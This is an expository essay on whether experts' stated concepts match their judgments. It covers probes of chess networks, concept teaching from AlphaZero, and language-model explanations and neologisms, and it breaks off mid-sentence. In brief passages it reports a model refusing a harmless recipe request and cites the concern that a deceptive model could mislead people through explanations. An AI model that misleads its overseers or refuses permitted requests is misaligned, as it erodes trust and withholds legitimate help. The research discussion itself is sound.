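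The task may have encouraged people to adopt a rule on purpose. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice, they made 100 choices in a row, and they were free to decide what they wanted in a home. Someone who settles on "I'll go by size" has that thought in short-term memory and can report it later, as Ericsson and Simon's model predicts. A chess master has less freedom, because the game determines how much an outpost is worth. She has learned to judge its worth from thousands of positions, perhaps without ever choosing a weight. The students who priced diamonds were closer to her situation, since they had to learn weights they couldn't choose, but they had only four cues, each already given as a number.

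Slovic retells a story about a radiologist famous for his diagnoses. When asked why he thought a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour that had spread, he replied, "Because it looks like it!" Researchers can still fit weights to such a person's judgments if they list the possible signs themselves. Slovic and two colleagues did this with radiologists judging whether stomach ulcers were malignant, and a weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. This shows which of the listed signs go with a diagnosis, but not that radiologists pick out those signs and add them up.

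The same would be true of chess. Researchers could list outposts, king safety, space and other concepts from chess books, fit weights to a master's preferences, and ask her to state her own weights. Unlike the Plymouth researchers, they couldn't combine the cues at random, because moving one pawn can create an outpost, open a line towards a king and change how much space each side has. A list can also leave out what matters most, which is why the articulability gap is worth measuring too. Suppose the master is responding to a familiar arrangement of pieces that isn't on the list but often occurs with an outpost. The fitted weight for outposts would then include the effect of the whole arrangement. If the master also said that outposts matter a great deal to her, her stated and fitted weights would agree even though both were wrong.

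## Looking for experts' concepts inside chess networks

Like a fitted weight, a probe for outposts can go wrong by picking up something that usually occurs with an outpost, such as a typical best move.

### From Stockfish's formulas to AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. For concepts, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, whose programmers had written them to measure king safety, mobility, threats and other things players talk about. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a side still has both bishops. A computer could therefore label any position without human annotators, and each probe had between 50,000 and 100,000 positions to learn from.

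McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network, and repeated this for versions saved at different points in training. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy typically rose through the first ten layers and then levelled off, but for whether a side faces checkmate on the next move, it kept rising through the last layer. Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers once training had passed 100,000 steps.

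A layer can't add facts about the position that were missing from the input, but it can make the facts already there easier to read. To measure this, the researchers also trained probes on the raw input and on the network before any training. These probes scored low for many concepts, so training the network had made those concepts easier to read. Probes trained on random labels scored zero, as expected.

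The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of Stockfish's concepts to AlphaZero's own evaluations, much as psychologists fit weights to doctors' prescriptions. The weights for the pieces were close to the values in beginners' books. Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which covers combinations of pieces, had a weight near zero in the fully trained network. Probes could detect it in early layers but not in the last one. McGrath and colleagues thought this was consistent with the score having no direct role in the evaluation, but warned that their methods show correlation, not causation.

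They also suggested that so many concepts level off or fade because the later layers might be used to choose a move or to compute something that wasn't on the list of concepts.

### Six concepts and three probes

Lomasov and colleagues studied a different network and used positions that people had sorted by hand. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built this 270-million-parameter network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* by training it to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations of 15 billion moves. Given a position and a legal move, it estimates the chance of winning after that move. To play, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the best estimate. The program never searches ahead, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

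The network's input consists of 79 tokens. Most describe the board, and one represents the move. At each layer, every token is represented by 1,024 numbers. Lomasov and colleagues say the network has 18 layers, while Ruoss and colleagues say 16. If it has 16, then layer 15, the deepest layer analyzed, is the last or second-to-last layer.

The labels for ordinary chess came from the Strategic Test Suite, which groups 1,500 positions by theme. Lomasov and colleagues used six themes: knight outposts, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, open files and diagonals, and pawn advances on each side of the board. They also collected 240 positions, 40 per concept, from high-level games of Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so memorised openings are useless. Players rated above 2200, roughly master strength, labelled the Chess960 positions.

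Their most accurate probe was a sparse concept vector, a method they adapted from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), in which grandmasters studied new concepts found in AlphaZero. Let r⁺ be the list of numbers for a position with the concept, and r⁻ the list for a position without it. The probe is a list of weights, v, and a position's score, v·r, is the weighted sum of its numbers. A good v gives positions with the concept higher scores than positions without it. To find one, the researchers look for the v with the smallest loss:

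L(v) = λ(|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₁₀₂₄|) + average of max(0, v·r⁻ − v·r⁺)

The average is over pairs of positions, one with the concept and one without. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the position with the concept scores at least as high as the other, and otherwise adds the shortfall. The λ term penalizes large weights, which pushes the probe to rely on as few numbers as possible.

Suppose each position had only two numbers and λ were 0.1. In one pair, the position with an outpost is (3, 1) and the one without is (1, 2). In the other pair, the position with an outpost is (2, 4) and the one without is (1, 4).

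| v | Scores in one pair (with, without) | Scores in the other pair (with, without) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 2 | 4, 4 | 0.6 |
| (1, 1) | 4, 3 | 6, 5 | 0.2 |

The vector (1, 0) has the smallest loss of the three, because the first number is enough to put both pairs in the right order. (The formula as printed has an even smaller loss, zero, when all the weights are zero and v separates nothing. A working version needs some further condition, for example that the position with the outpost must score at least 1 point higher. With that condition, (1, 0) is the best vector of all.)

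Their next probe, logistic regression, takes a weighted sum of the same 1,024 numbers but converts it into a probability, and labels a position "outpost" if that probability exceeds 50 percent. Both probes use only the token for the network's preferred move. The last probe, a small neural network, uses all 79 tokens.

The researchers trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on new positions from both ordinary chess and Chess960. The table gives the percentage correct. Since they matched positions with a concept to positions without it, guessing would give 50 percent.

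| Concept | Concept vector, ordinary chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, ordinary chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of a/b/c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advance of f/g/h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
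| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

The concept vector may look better than logistic regression partly because its test is easier. Its formula has no threshold for deciding whether a single position has an outpost, so the natural way to score it is to count how often it ranks a position with an outpost above one without. If the scores for the two kinds of position follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that labels 80 percent of single positions correctly will order about 88 percent of pairs correctly.

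Lomasov and colleagues ran the probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Accuracy peaked at about 86 percent in layers 2 and 5 and fell to between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. They concluded that the network represents chess as humans do in its early layers and departs from human concepts in later ones.

### Labels that describe a move

The only human data in Lomasov and colleagues' experiment were the labels, so it didn't measure how any human thinks. The labels for ordinary chess came from a test suite for chess engines, not from masters explaining their judgments. According to the website Rebel13, strong engines analysed every position in the suite, and the four best moves earn between 1 and 10 points. The theme used to label a position therefore describes what a good move there would do.

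Some themes are also narrower or wider than the concept a player would name. Swaminathan (2010), who compiled the positions on control of the centre with Dann Corbit, described them in *STS (v12.0)* as positions in which a player posts a piece in the centre, and added, "No pawn moves." Most chess teachers would say that pawns control the centre too. The positions for knight outposts appeared in *STS (v3.0)* (2009) under the heading "Knight Outposts/Centralization/Repositioning", so in some of them the best move may simply bring a knight to a better square. If the positions "without" an outpost came from other themes, some may contain one anyway, since each position is assigned only one theme.

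A simpler explanation for the high accuracy in early layers, which nobody has tested, is that the probes recognise the moves themselves. The labels describe moves, and the two best probes read the move's token. Each possible move has its own token, and by layer 2 the numbers for that token may not have changed much. When the theme is an advance of the a, b or c pawn, the best move is usually such an advance, and a strong network will often choose it, so a probe could do well just by recognising moves such as b2 to b4. It could do something similar for outposts, because only a knight can go from c3 to d5.

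This would also explain why accuracy falls. The network has to turn its input into an estimate of the chance of winning, and by the last layers, how good the move is matters more than which pawn made it. The probes would become less accurate at identifying the move even if the network had never processed the position the way humans do.

The explanation is probably incomplete. A probe that could read the move perfectly should score close to 100 percent on pawn advances, but the best one scored 83 to 85 percent. The network sometimes prefers a different move, and players also advance these pawns in positions with other themes. The probes were also trained on only about 100 positions per theme, while there are 1,968 possible moves. A simple check would be to train a probe on the move alone, without the network. If it did as well as the probe at layer 2, the layer 2 result would not be evidence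 of how the network handles outposts.

### What a low score leaves open

A concept may still be present at layer 15 even if the probes can't detect it there. The all-token probe shows how easily a probe can miss available information. It receives everything that logistic regression receives, plus the numbers for the other 78 tokens, so it has at least as much information. Yet on ordinary chess it scored only 57 to 67 percent, between 12 and 17 points below logistic regression on each concept, probably because it had too many inputs and too few examples. Lomasov and colleagues took its low scores as a sign that the network's information becomes "increasingly alien", but logistic regression, a simpler probe, scored higher on the same positions.

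Logistic regression and the concept vector have their own limitations at layer 15. Both use only a single token, and the network may store facts about the knight in the tokens for the board. Both also use weighted sums, so they would miss a concept the network encodes in a more complicated way. McGrath and colleagues' probes were equally simple but were trained on several hundred times as many examples.

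Even if the concept were gone by layer 15, that wouldn't show that the network thinks differently from a person. A chess master might choose a knight move because of an outpost, then reach for the piece. A researcher who recorded only the brain activity controlling her hand might find no trace of the outpost. To say that late layers differ from human thinking, researchers would need to know which stage of human thinking to compare them with, and Lomasov and colleagues had no measurements of any stage.

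The moves the late layers produce don't seem alien to strong players either. Ruoss and colleagues asked players of at least national master level to analyse the network's games, and they described its style in ordinary chess terms, saying that it rarely exposed its own king and often gave up material to expose the opponent's. One found it "more enjoyable than playing a normal engine". This is only weak evidence about the network's internal workings, since chess players can describe almost any game in these terms.

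### Readable and used

Even if a probe reads outposts reliably from layer 2, and isn't just recognising moves, the network may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, explains that a representation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access.

In image networks that count objects, researchers have found a mismatch between what probes can read and what affects the answer. These networks split a picture into patches, each with its own token. Researchers can test whether a token affects the count by replacing its activity with activity from a different picture, a method called patching. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes could read the count accurately from the objects' tokens in the last layer, but patching those tokens no longer affected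 the answer. In the middle layers, patching the objects' tokens changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count there.

The high probe accuracy at layer 2 in the chess study could mean that this layer is like the last layer of the counting networks, where probes could read the information but it had no effect on the answer. Layer 15, where accuracy was low, could be like the counting networks' middle layers, which affected the answer in ways the probes missed. Chess networks may not work this way, but probe accuracy alone can't rule it out.

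*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activity down into separate features and finds which ones a probe relies on. The model also used some of these features, and deleting those changed its output much more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe used. So a probe can rely on a mix of information that drives a decision and information that merely accompanies it.

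### Unfamiliar starting positions

Lomasov and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percent on Chess960, but their figures show smaller losses. Across the six concepts and three probes, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. It fell by 10 points or more in only four of the 18 comparisons. Even as a proportion of the original accuracy, the losses range from 2 to 15 percent.

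Accuracy still fell in every comparison. The researchers think this is because the network has memorised typical patterns instead of learning the concepts. But the labels changed along with the positions. The probes learned "outpost" from the people who wrote an engine test and were then tested against the judgments of other players, who had picked positions that clearly showed the concept. If the two groups used the word differently, accuracy would fall even if the network treated both kinds of position alike.

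The samples were also small. If the researchers tested 40 Chess960 positions with outposts and 40 without, an accuracy of 72 percent would have a standard error of about 5 points. The drop of 11 points for outposts would then be fairly convincing, but the drop of 1.5 points for control of the centre could easily be chance. Accuracy fell least for control of the centre with all three probes, which makes sense because the central squares are the same however the pieces start.

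Lomasov and colleagues also trained and tested probes on Chess960 positions alone. The logistic regression probe for outposts scored 58.9 percent, compared with 67.9 percent when trained on ordinary chess. They suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. But holding back a fifth of the positions for testing left only 32 examples of an outpost for setting the probe's 1,024 weights.

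Part of their case is that the network plays badly at Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues found that the rating of their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, fell from 2054 to 1539 in this variant, but how far the large network's rating would fall is unknown.

### Late layers in two other networks

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the late layers of Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that learned by playing itself. They skipped the layers after a chosen point and passed the activity straight to the part of the network that picks moves, to see what the network would have played at that stage. Most of the improvement came late, with the network's rating rising from about 350 from the input alone to 1,080 after layer 10 and 2,270 at the end.

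In some chess puzzles, a middle layer of the network ranked the correct move first, but the final output ranked a different move first. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. Probes could still read the player's second move in the winning line with up to 79 percent accuracy. When the researchers cut a single connection that carried information about that second move, the correct first move often became less likely. This suggests that the network did use look-ahead in choosing its first move, but something later in the network outweighed it.

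To find out what, they measured which of Stockfish's concepts each layer's preferred moves would improve. For each legal move, they multiplied the change it would cause in a concept by the probability the layer gave that move, then added up the results. For example, if a layer gives a 70 percent probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30 percent to a move that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

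Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. Altering the activity in random directions helped much less.

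This experiment is better evidence about late layers than probe accuracy, because the researchers changed the network's activity and saw different moves. The late layers favoured king safety more, and king safety is one of the first things chess manuals tell players to check. The network's moves therefore shifted in how strongly they favoured one human concept over another, which is closer to a change in cue weights than to a drift away from human concepts. The experiment also doesn't prove that Leela represents king safety as players understand it. Sandmann and colleagues chose each direction by calculating how it would change the network's moves, so the network could respond without having any single internal feature for safety.

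Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied how depth relates to skill in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes a rating as part of its input. Litman could therefore make the same network play like a beginner rated 700 or an expert rated 2500. The network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Litman switched off each head in turn, recorded how much the network's score for a move changed, and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered.

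As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. It moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, and less for quiet moves and blunders. An early head contributed about the same to knight forks at every rating, while two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700. One of the deeper heads seems to link a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack both it and another piece.

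In Maia-3, skilled play depends more on a deep head that seems to follow the pattern of a fork, which chess players know by name. That would be odd if chess networks moved away from human concepts in their deeper layers. But Litman didn't test whether concepts become easier or harder to read with depth. Maia-3 also learned to copy people, and a network that learned only to win could develop differently.

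Lomasov and colleagues say their network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable, but they base this on comparing early and late layers of one finished network. McGrath and colleagues' comparison is closer to the question, because they followed AlphaZero as it got stronger. Many of the concepts they tested became easier to read from the network. There were exceptions, such as Stockfish's formula for threats, which matched AlphaZero's activity more closely early on than later. AlphaZero may have found a better way to judge threats than Stockfish's programmers did, and it could have done so without becoming less like a human master.

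### Controls that would make the test stronger

Some useful controls need only the existing data. Researchers could shuffle the labels and retrain the probes, which should do no better than guessing. If they did better, near-identical positions had probably ended up in both the training and the test data. Researchers could also train probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, as in the AlphaZero study, to measure how much of the accuracy comes from what the network has learned.

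To test whether a probe is only recognising moves, researchers should compare positions with the same best move. For example, a knight might go from c3 to d5 in both positions, but an enemy pawn can attack it there in only one. A probe that tells these positions apart must be detecting something about the pawns. Shuffling the labels wouldn't test this, because it also breaks the link between moves and labels.

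To test whether the network uses the concept, researchers have to intervene on it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes interventions as "an important validity check" on probes. Methods such as Amnesic Probing and LEACE remove the information a linear probe could read about a concept. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), which reviews these methods, adds that an edit should change the targeted information without damaging the rest. If the network uses the outpost concept, removing it should lower the network's estimates for moves that put a knight on an outpost and leave its estimates for unrelated rook moves mostly unchanged. Removing a random direction of the same size should have less effect.

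None of these controls would show that the network judges knights as masters do. To test that, researchers could give masters and the network the same pairs of positions, differing only in a pawn that determines whether a knight has an outpost, and compare how much their evaluations change. Records of players' eye movements could help show which squares the masters considered. If removing the outpost changed the network's evaluations a lot but the masters' judgments very little, the network would be giving outposts more weight than the masters do, however accurately a probe could read the outpost label.

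## Whether stated concepts work for teaching and explaining

A chess network that evaluates knights differently from a master might still use the word "outpost" well enough to teach a pupil or explain a move. Some researchers think sharing such words with machines matters beyond teaching chess.

### Shared concepts before shared values

Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to make them share values. In one of their examples, a young child and an adult are dividing juice. The child has watched someone pour equal amounts into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, but believes the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult may both want to divide the juice fairly and still be unable to agree on how. Similarly, a rule that protects pedestrians doesn't help someone whom a car's software fails to classify as a pedestrian. Rane and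 colleagues mention a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because, in their account, it had no concept of a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

In both examples, the problem is disagreement about which cases a word covers. The child and the adult need to agree on which glass holds more, but the adult doesn't have to describe accurately how she judges volume. Similarly, most people can't say how they recognise a pedestrian, but a car could still protect pedestrians if its software picked out the same ones people do.

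Rane and colleagues want mutual understanding to rest on "a shared conceptual structure" and not only on agreement about words, partly because a system that has agreed with people on every case so far may disagree on the next. But that structure is whatever leads people to apply a word as they do, and experts may misdescribe it when they explain their judgments. The argument therefore supports testing machines on how people apply a concept, especially in unusual cases, but it is not a reason to give special authority to experts' accounts of their own judgment. In line with this reading, Rane and colleagues suggest measuring what people take a word such as "apple" to mean and expecting a machine to understand it as well as a reasonable person would.

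Their claim that concepts must come first is too strong. If the adult pours equal amounts and lets the child choose a glass, both will be satisfied, even though they still disagree about which glass holds more. But the adult could cheat by pouring less juice into the tall glass, and the child would take it happily. Developers run a similar risk when they train AI systems on people's rankings of the systems' behaviour. Rane and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether such training gives a system human-like concepts, so people may approve of its behaviour without knowing in which cases they and the system will disagree.

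### The case for reasons found afterwards

If people only need to understand a stated concept and check it, a post hoc explanation might be good enough. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), proposed that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade. On this view, a chess master who explains a knight move by saying "because it has an outpost" is arguing for the move, and other players can challenge her argument, for example by replying that Black can trade a bishop for the knight. If her reason holds up against such replies, it is a good reason to play the move, even if she thought of it after choosing the move.

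Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people also benefit from making up reasons for themselves. A person who rationalizes, in his sense, acts first, then works out what beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and often adopts them. His example is an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back because it believed heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it acted but has learned something true about heights. Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction". Instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information, and rationalization turns some of it into beliefs that a person can reason with.

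The theory fits chess masters well, since their habits come from thousands of games. A master might move her knight to d5 out of habit, ask herself what would make this a good move, and arrive at a principle about outposts. The principle would poorly describe how she chose the move, but it could still help a pupil. She might also start looking for outposts because of it, so an explanation she came up with after one move would guide her choices in the next game.

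Cushman claims only that rationalizing is useful on average. He cites an experiment in which researchers tricked people into believing they had chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People who thought they had picked Greece came to like it more, although they had made no choice to learn from. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, dispute that rationalization is useful because it makes people's beliefs more accurate. If they are right that it mainly makes people more predictable, a chess master's stated concepts could help others predict her future play and still be bad advice on how to play.

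A more serious problem is that a persuasive reason can hide the real one. A colleague checking the Plymouth doctors' reasons against a textbook would have approved of "family history of heart disease", although it seldom had a detectable effect on their prescriptions. Arguing about a reason can show whether it is good, but not whether it influenced the decision. A good reason may be enough for a pupil, but not for someone who wants to predict the next decision.

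Having to argue for a choice can also change the choice. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that people who reason in order to defend themselves favour choices that are "easy to justify but not necessarily better." A master who expects to explain her move might choose one with a textbook reason over a stronger one she can't put into words.

### Teaching grandmasters without naming the concept

It is easier to test whether a concept is useful for teaching, because researchers can measure what pupils do before and after a lesson. For example, researchers put into words what an expert saw in pictures of chicks, and a page of instructions then helped beginners sort the pictures. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach concepts that no human expert had stated. They looked inside AlphaZero for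 ideas missing from human play and taught them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and estimating how good each one is. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others that it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ its activity at the same step of a rejected one. Like Lomasov and colleagues, who later adapted this method for their probes, the researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that were as small as possible. Here the weights had to satisfy

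v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Such a vector represents something that the preferred plan has at least as much of as the other plan at every step. The researchers reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something. The method requires no labeled positions. To find advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

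They then tested whether each concept was teachable. They collected positions in which AlphaZero's plan fitted the concept's vector and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in them. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a concept's positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

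To check for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the network's activity on grandmasters' games and from its activity on AlphaZero's own games. They dropped another 27.1 percent because AlphaZero's games did not consistently give the closer match. A concept that passed this filter was hard to find in AlphaZero's encoding of the human games, but grandmasters might still know the idea and seldom get a chance to play it.

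The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
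|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but with eight gains and two losses it must be at least 0.3. Even so, chance alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

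It is less clear whether the players learned the particular concepts. The experiment had no control group of grandmasters who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games and then took the same test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, although they think players this strong already do this. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

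Schut and colleagues never showed the players a name for any concept, and they had trouble finding names themselves. They describe one concept as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. For another, they admit that it may not be clear what two of the puzzles have in common. In one, White's bishop provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. In the other, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

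People may therefore be able to learn a concept from examples before anyone has a word for it. But a few examples fit many possible lessons, as in Quine's example of the linguist and the rabbit, and a player who finds the right move may have learned a different concept from the one the vector encodes. The grandmaster could explain the quiet queen move in ordinary chess language (it "stops Ne4 and protects f4"), but that language wasn't enough to describe what linked the move to the other puzzle.

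### Testing an explanation on new positions

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, measured whether an explanation applies beyond the position it was written for. They asked language models to explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another by naming motifs, which are features that a position either has or lacks. The models had to write each motif as a short computer program that specifies exactly which positions have it.

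The test used 100 positions from master games. In each, Stockfish's best move kept an advantage of about one pawn, and a weaker move lost it. Stockfish played on from both moves to produce more positions, and the language model saw four from each side. The researchers then tested its motifs on 24 positions it had not seen:

- Eight followed the best move and kept the advantage.
- Eight followed the weaker move.
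- Eight followed the best move, but a later mistake threw the advantage away.

A good motif is present in the positions that kept the advantage and absent from all the others. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positions, but it was also true after a later mistake had lost the advantage, so the pawn had little to do with why the move was good.

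When Press and Golubev simply asked for motifs, the models often named accidents like this. Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, gave one that required White's queen on d1 and Black's on a5. Its average score was 3.1 percent. They then used a method called BinProp, in which the model first builds a library of motifs over 100 rounds. BinProp tests each proposed motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions, and keeps it if it is more common in the winning ones and doesn't overlap too much with a better motif. To explain a move, it picks motifs from the library that fit the positions shown. Fable 5's average score rose to 29.6 percent, the highest of the eight models. The average across all eight rose from 7.9 to 23.5 percent.

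These scores are more useful for comparing motifs than as absolute measures. When the researchers built simple chess evaluators from sets of ten motifs, sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). But the scores are not the share of moves that the models explained correctly. A rule that flipped a coin for every position would average about 35 percent, more than any of the models. Real motifs can score lower because they tend to give the same answer for similar positions, and a motif present in all 24 positions scores zero.

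Some of the motifs in the libraries are familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops when the opponent doesn't. Others would be hard to teach. All but one of Fable 5's 20 motifs combined several ideas, and a motif from another model, GLM-5.2, counted only the pieces on a block of central squares. Press and Golubev also tested a method that starts from human concepts. It uses probes to pick the most relevant of 21 concepts in Leela Chess Zero and has a language model write a commentary about them. The method scored 5.1 percent with Fable 5 as the writer, but this may understate how good the commentaries were, because Fable 5 had to translate them into code and failed translations scored zero.

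Press and Golubev say their score doesn't test whether a motif reproduces Stockfish's reasoning. A motif with a high score could help a pupil recognise good positions without showing what the engine's output depends on.

### Which explanation masters prefer

The researchers also showed explanations to 15 titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, a title two ranks below grandmaster. Each question presented two positions and two explanations by the same model, one from direct prompting and one from BinProp. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better for White or Black. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 answers (95 percent confidence interval 48.5 to 70.9). The interval includes 50 percent, so the players may have had no overall preference.

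Two players answering the same question chose the same explanation 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had guessed. If the split were the same on every question, that would mean about three in four players preferred one explanation. Players chose the higher-scoring explanation 60.8 percent of the time overall and 77.5 percent of the time on questions where they were unanimous, so the score seems to match their preferences best when they agree with each other.

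The players may share a vocabulary despite their low agreement about explanations. Two masters could agree on every board about whether a knight has an outpost and still disagree about whether the outpost is why White is better. In some questions, the two explanations may also have been equally good or equally bad, so the players had to choose almost at random.

The disagreement is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants a label to record the concept that explains a position. If one master supplies the label, another might well have supplied a different one, and no network can match both. Calling one master's label "the expert concept" hides this disagreement. Researchers could instead ask several masters about each position, keep all their answers, and compare the network with each master separately. On questions like Press and Golubev's, a network that agreed with individual masters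 63 percent of the time would match them as well as they match one another.

### Learning a machine's concepts

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that people learn unfamiliar machine concepts through conversation. They imagine a talking version of AlphaZero teaching a player a concept called "super_chess_37". It might find that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then set puzzles at the right level and answer her questions. To test her, it would show her new positions and ask whether each is an example of the concept. This would test what she had learned more directly than Schut and colleagues' study did, because their grandmasters only had to find the right move.

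A machine's explanations of itself may be as unreliable as a human expert's. Kim and colleagues write that models "do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers who can't explain the grammar they use. They suggest, among other things, that researchers alter a model's internal activity while it describes the effects, then compare its description with what they changed. They don't think conversation is the best tool for safety-critical uses, because a deceptive model could mislead people.

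Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for machine concepts because they worry that familiar words lead people to assume too much. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron", but what it tracked may differ from what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues prefer new words to longer descriptions in existing ones. They argue that people could manage without the word "house", but would need a clumsy description every time and couldn't form words like "houseboat".

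Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adjusting only the numbers that represent it, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In one experiment, the word stood for a good response as judged by the model itself, Google's Gemma. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for extremely good responses, Gemma gave the results an average of 3.8 out of 5, slightly higher than the 3.2 it gave when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. This is consistent with its scoring, because its lowest-scoring answers were often refusals.

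A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model can describe what its new words mean. The researchers taught a small version of Gemma seven new words, asked it to describe each one in English, and then used the description in place of the word. On average, the words moved Gemma's answers 92 percent of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples, and the descriptions moved them 83 percent. But for a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the word moved them 103 percent and the description only 32 percent, so the description left out much of what the model had learned from the examples.

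Gemma also listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models responded to "lack" as a request to be brief, which few English speakers would have guessed. So models can share a use of an ordinary word that people would misunderstand.

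## Models built from stated criteria compared with models built from behaviour

Gemma's descriptions of its new words left out some of what it had learned from examples. People may similarly leave out some of what guides their judgments when they explain them. The articulability gap measures this loss by comparing a model limited to criteria stated in words with one trained directly on the judgments.

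### How much of a preference fits into words

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured this gap in coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Their data cover 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments. They recorded what had already happened to each text instead of asking people for opinions. For example, they recorded whether a conference accepted a paper, an editor put an article on the homepage or readers voted for a joke. They used these records to build 42 tasks, in each of which a model predicts one such outcome.

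They compared three models on each task:

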